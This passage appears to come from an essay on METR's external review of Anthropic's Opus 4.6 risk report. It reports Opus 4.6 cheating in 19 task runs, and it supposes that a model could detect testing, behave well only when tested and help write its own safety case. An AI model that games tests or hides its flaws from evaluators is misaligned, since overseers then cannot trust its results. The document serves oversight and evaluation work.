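A survey in the Opus 4.6 risk report shows how much a summary can leave out. According to the report, none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. METR pointed out that three of them had originally thought this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but they may also have felt pressure. METR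 knew about the original answers because Anthropic had published them in a separate document, and a reviewer who had only the risk report would have seen a unanimous result.

Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more suspicious of the company's other experiments. A less cooperative developer could have kept the problems to itself.

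While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the set-ups and the methods of detecting cheating differed, but it gave METR an independent reason to doubt Anthropic's account of the model's behaviour. METR has since published its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

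Independent testing would not fully remove the evidence advantage if the model can detect when anyone is testing it. The model might then behave well in the tests and also help to write the safety case that cites them. Every document could be accurate and still not reveal the flaw, however long reviewers spent reading. Embedded evaluators with access to internal records would have a better chance of finding it, particularly if those records covered the model's ordinary work. METR recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. It also recommended reserving some tests that the company never uses to improve its models, so that a good score would be less likely to reflect training for the test.
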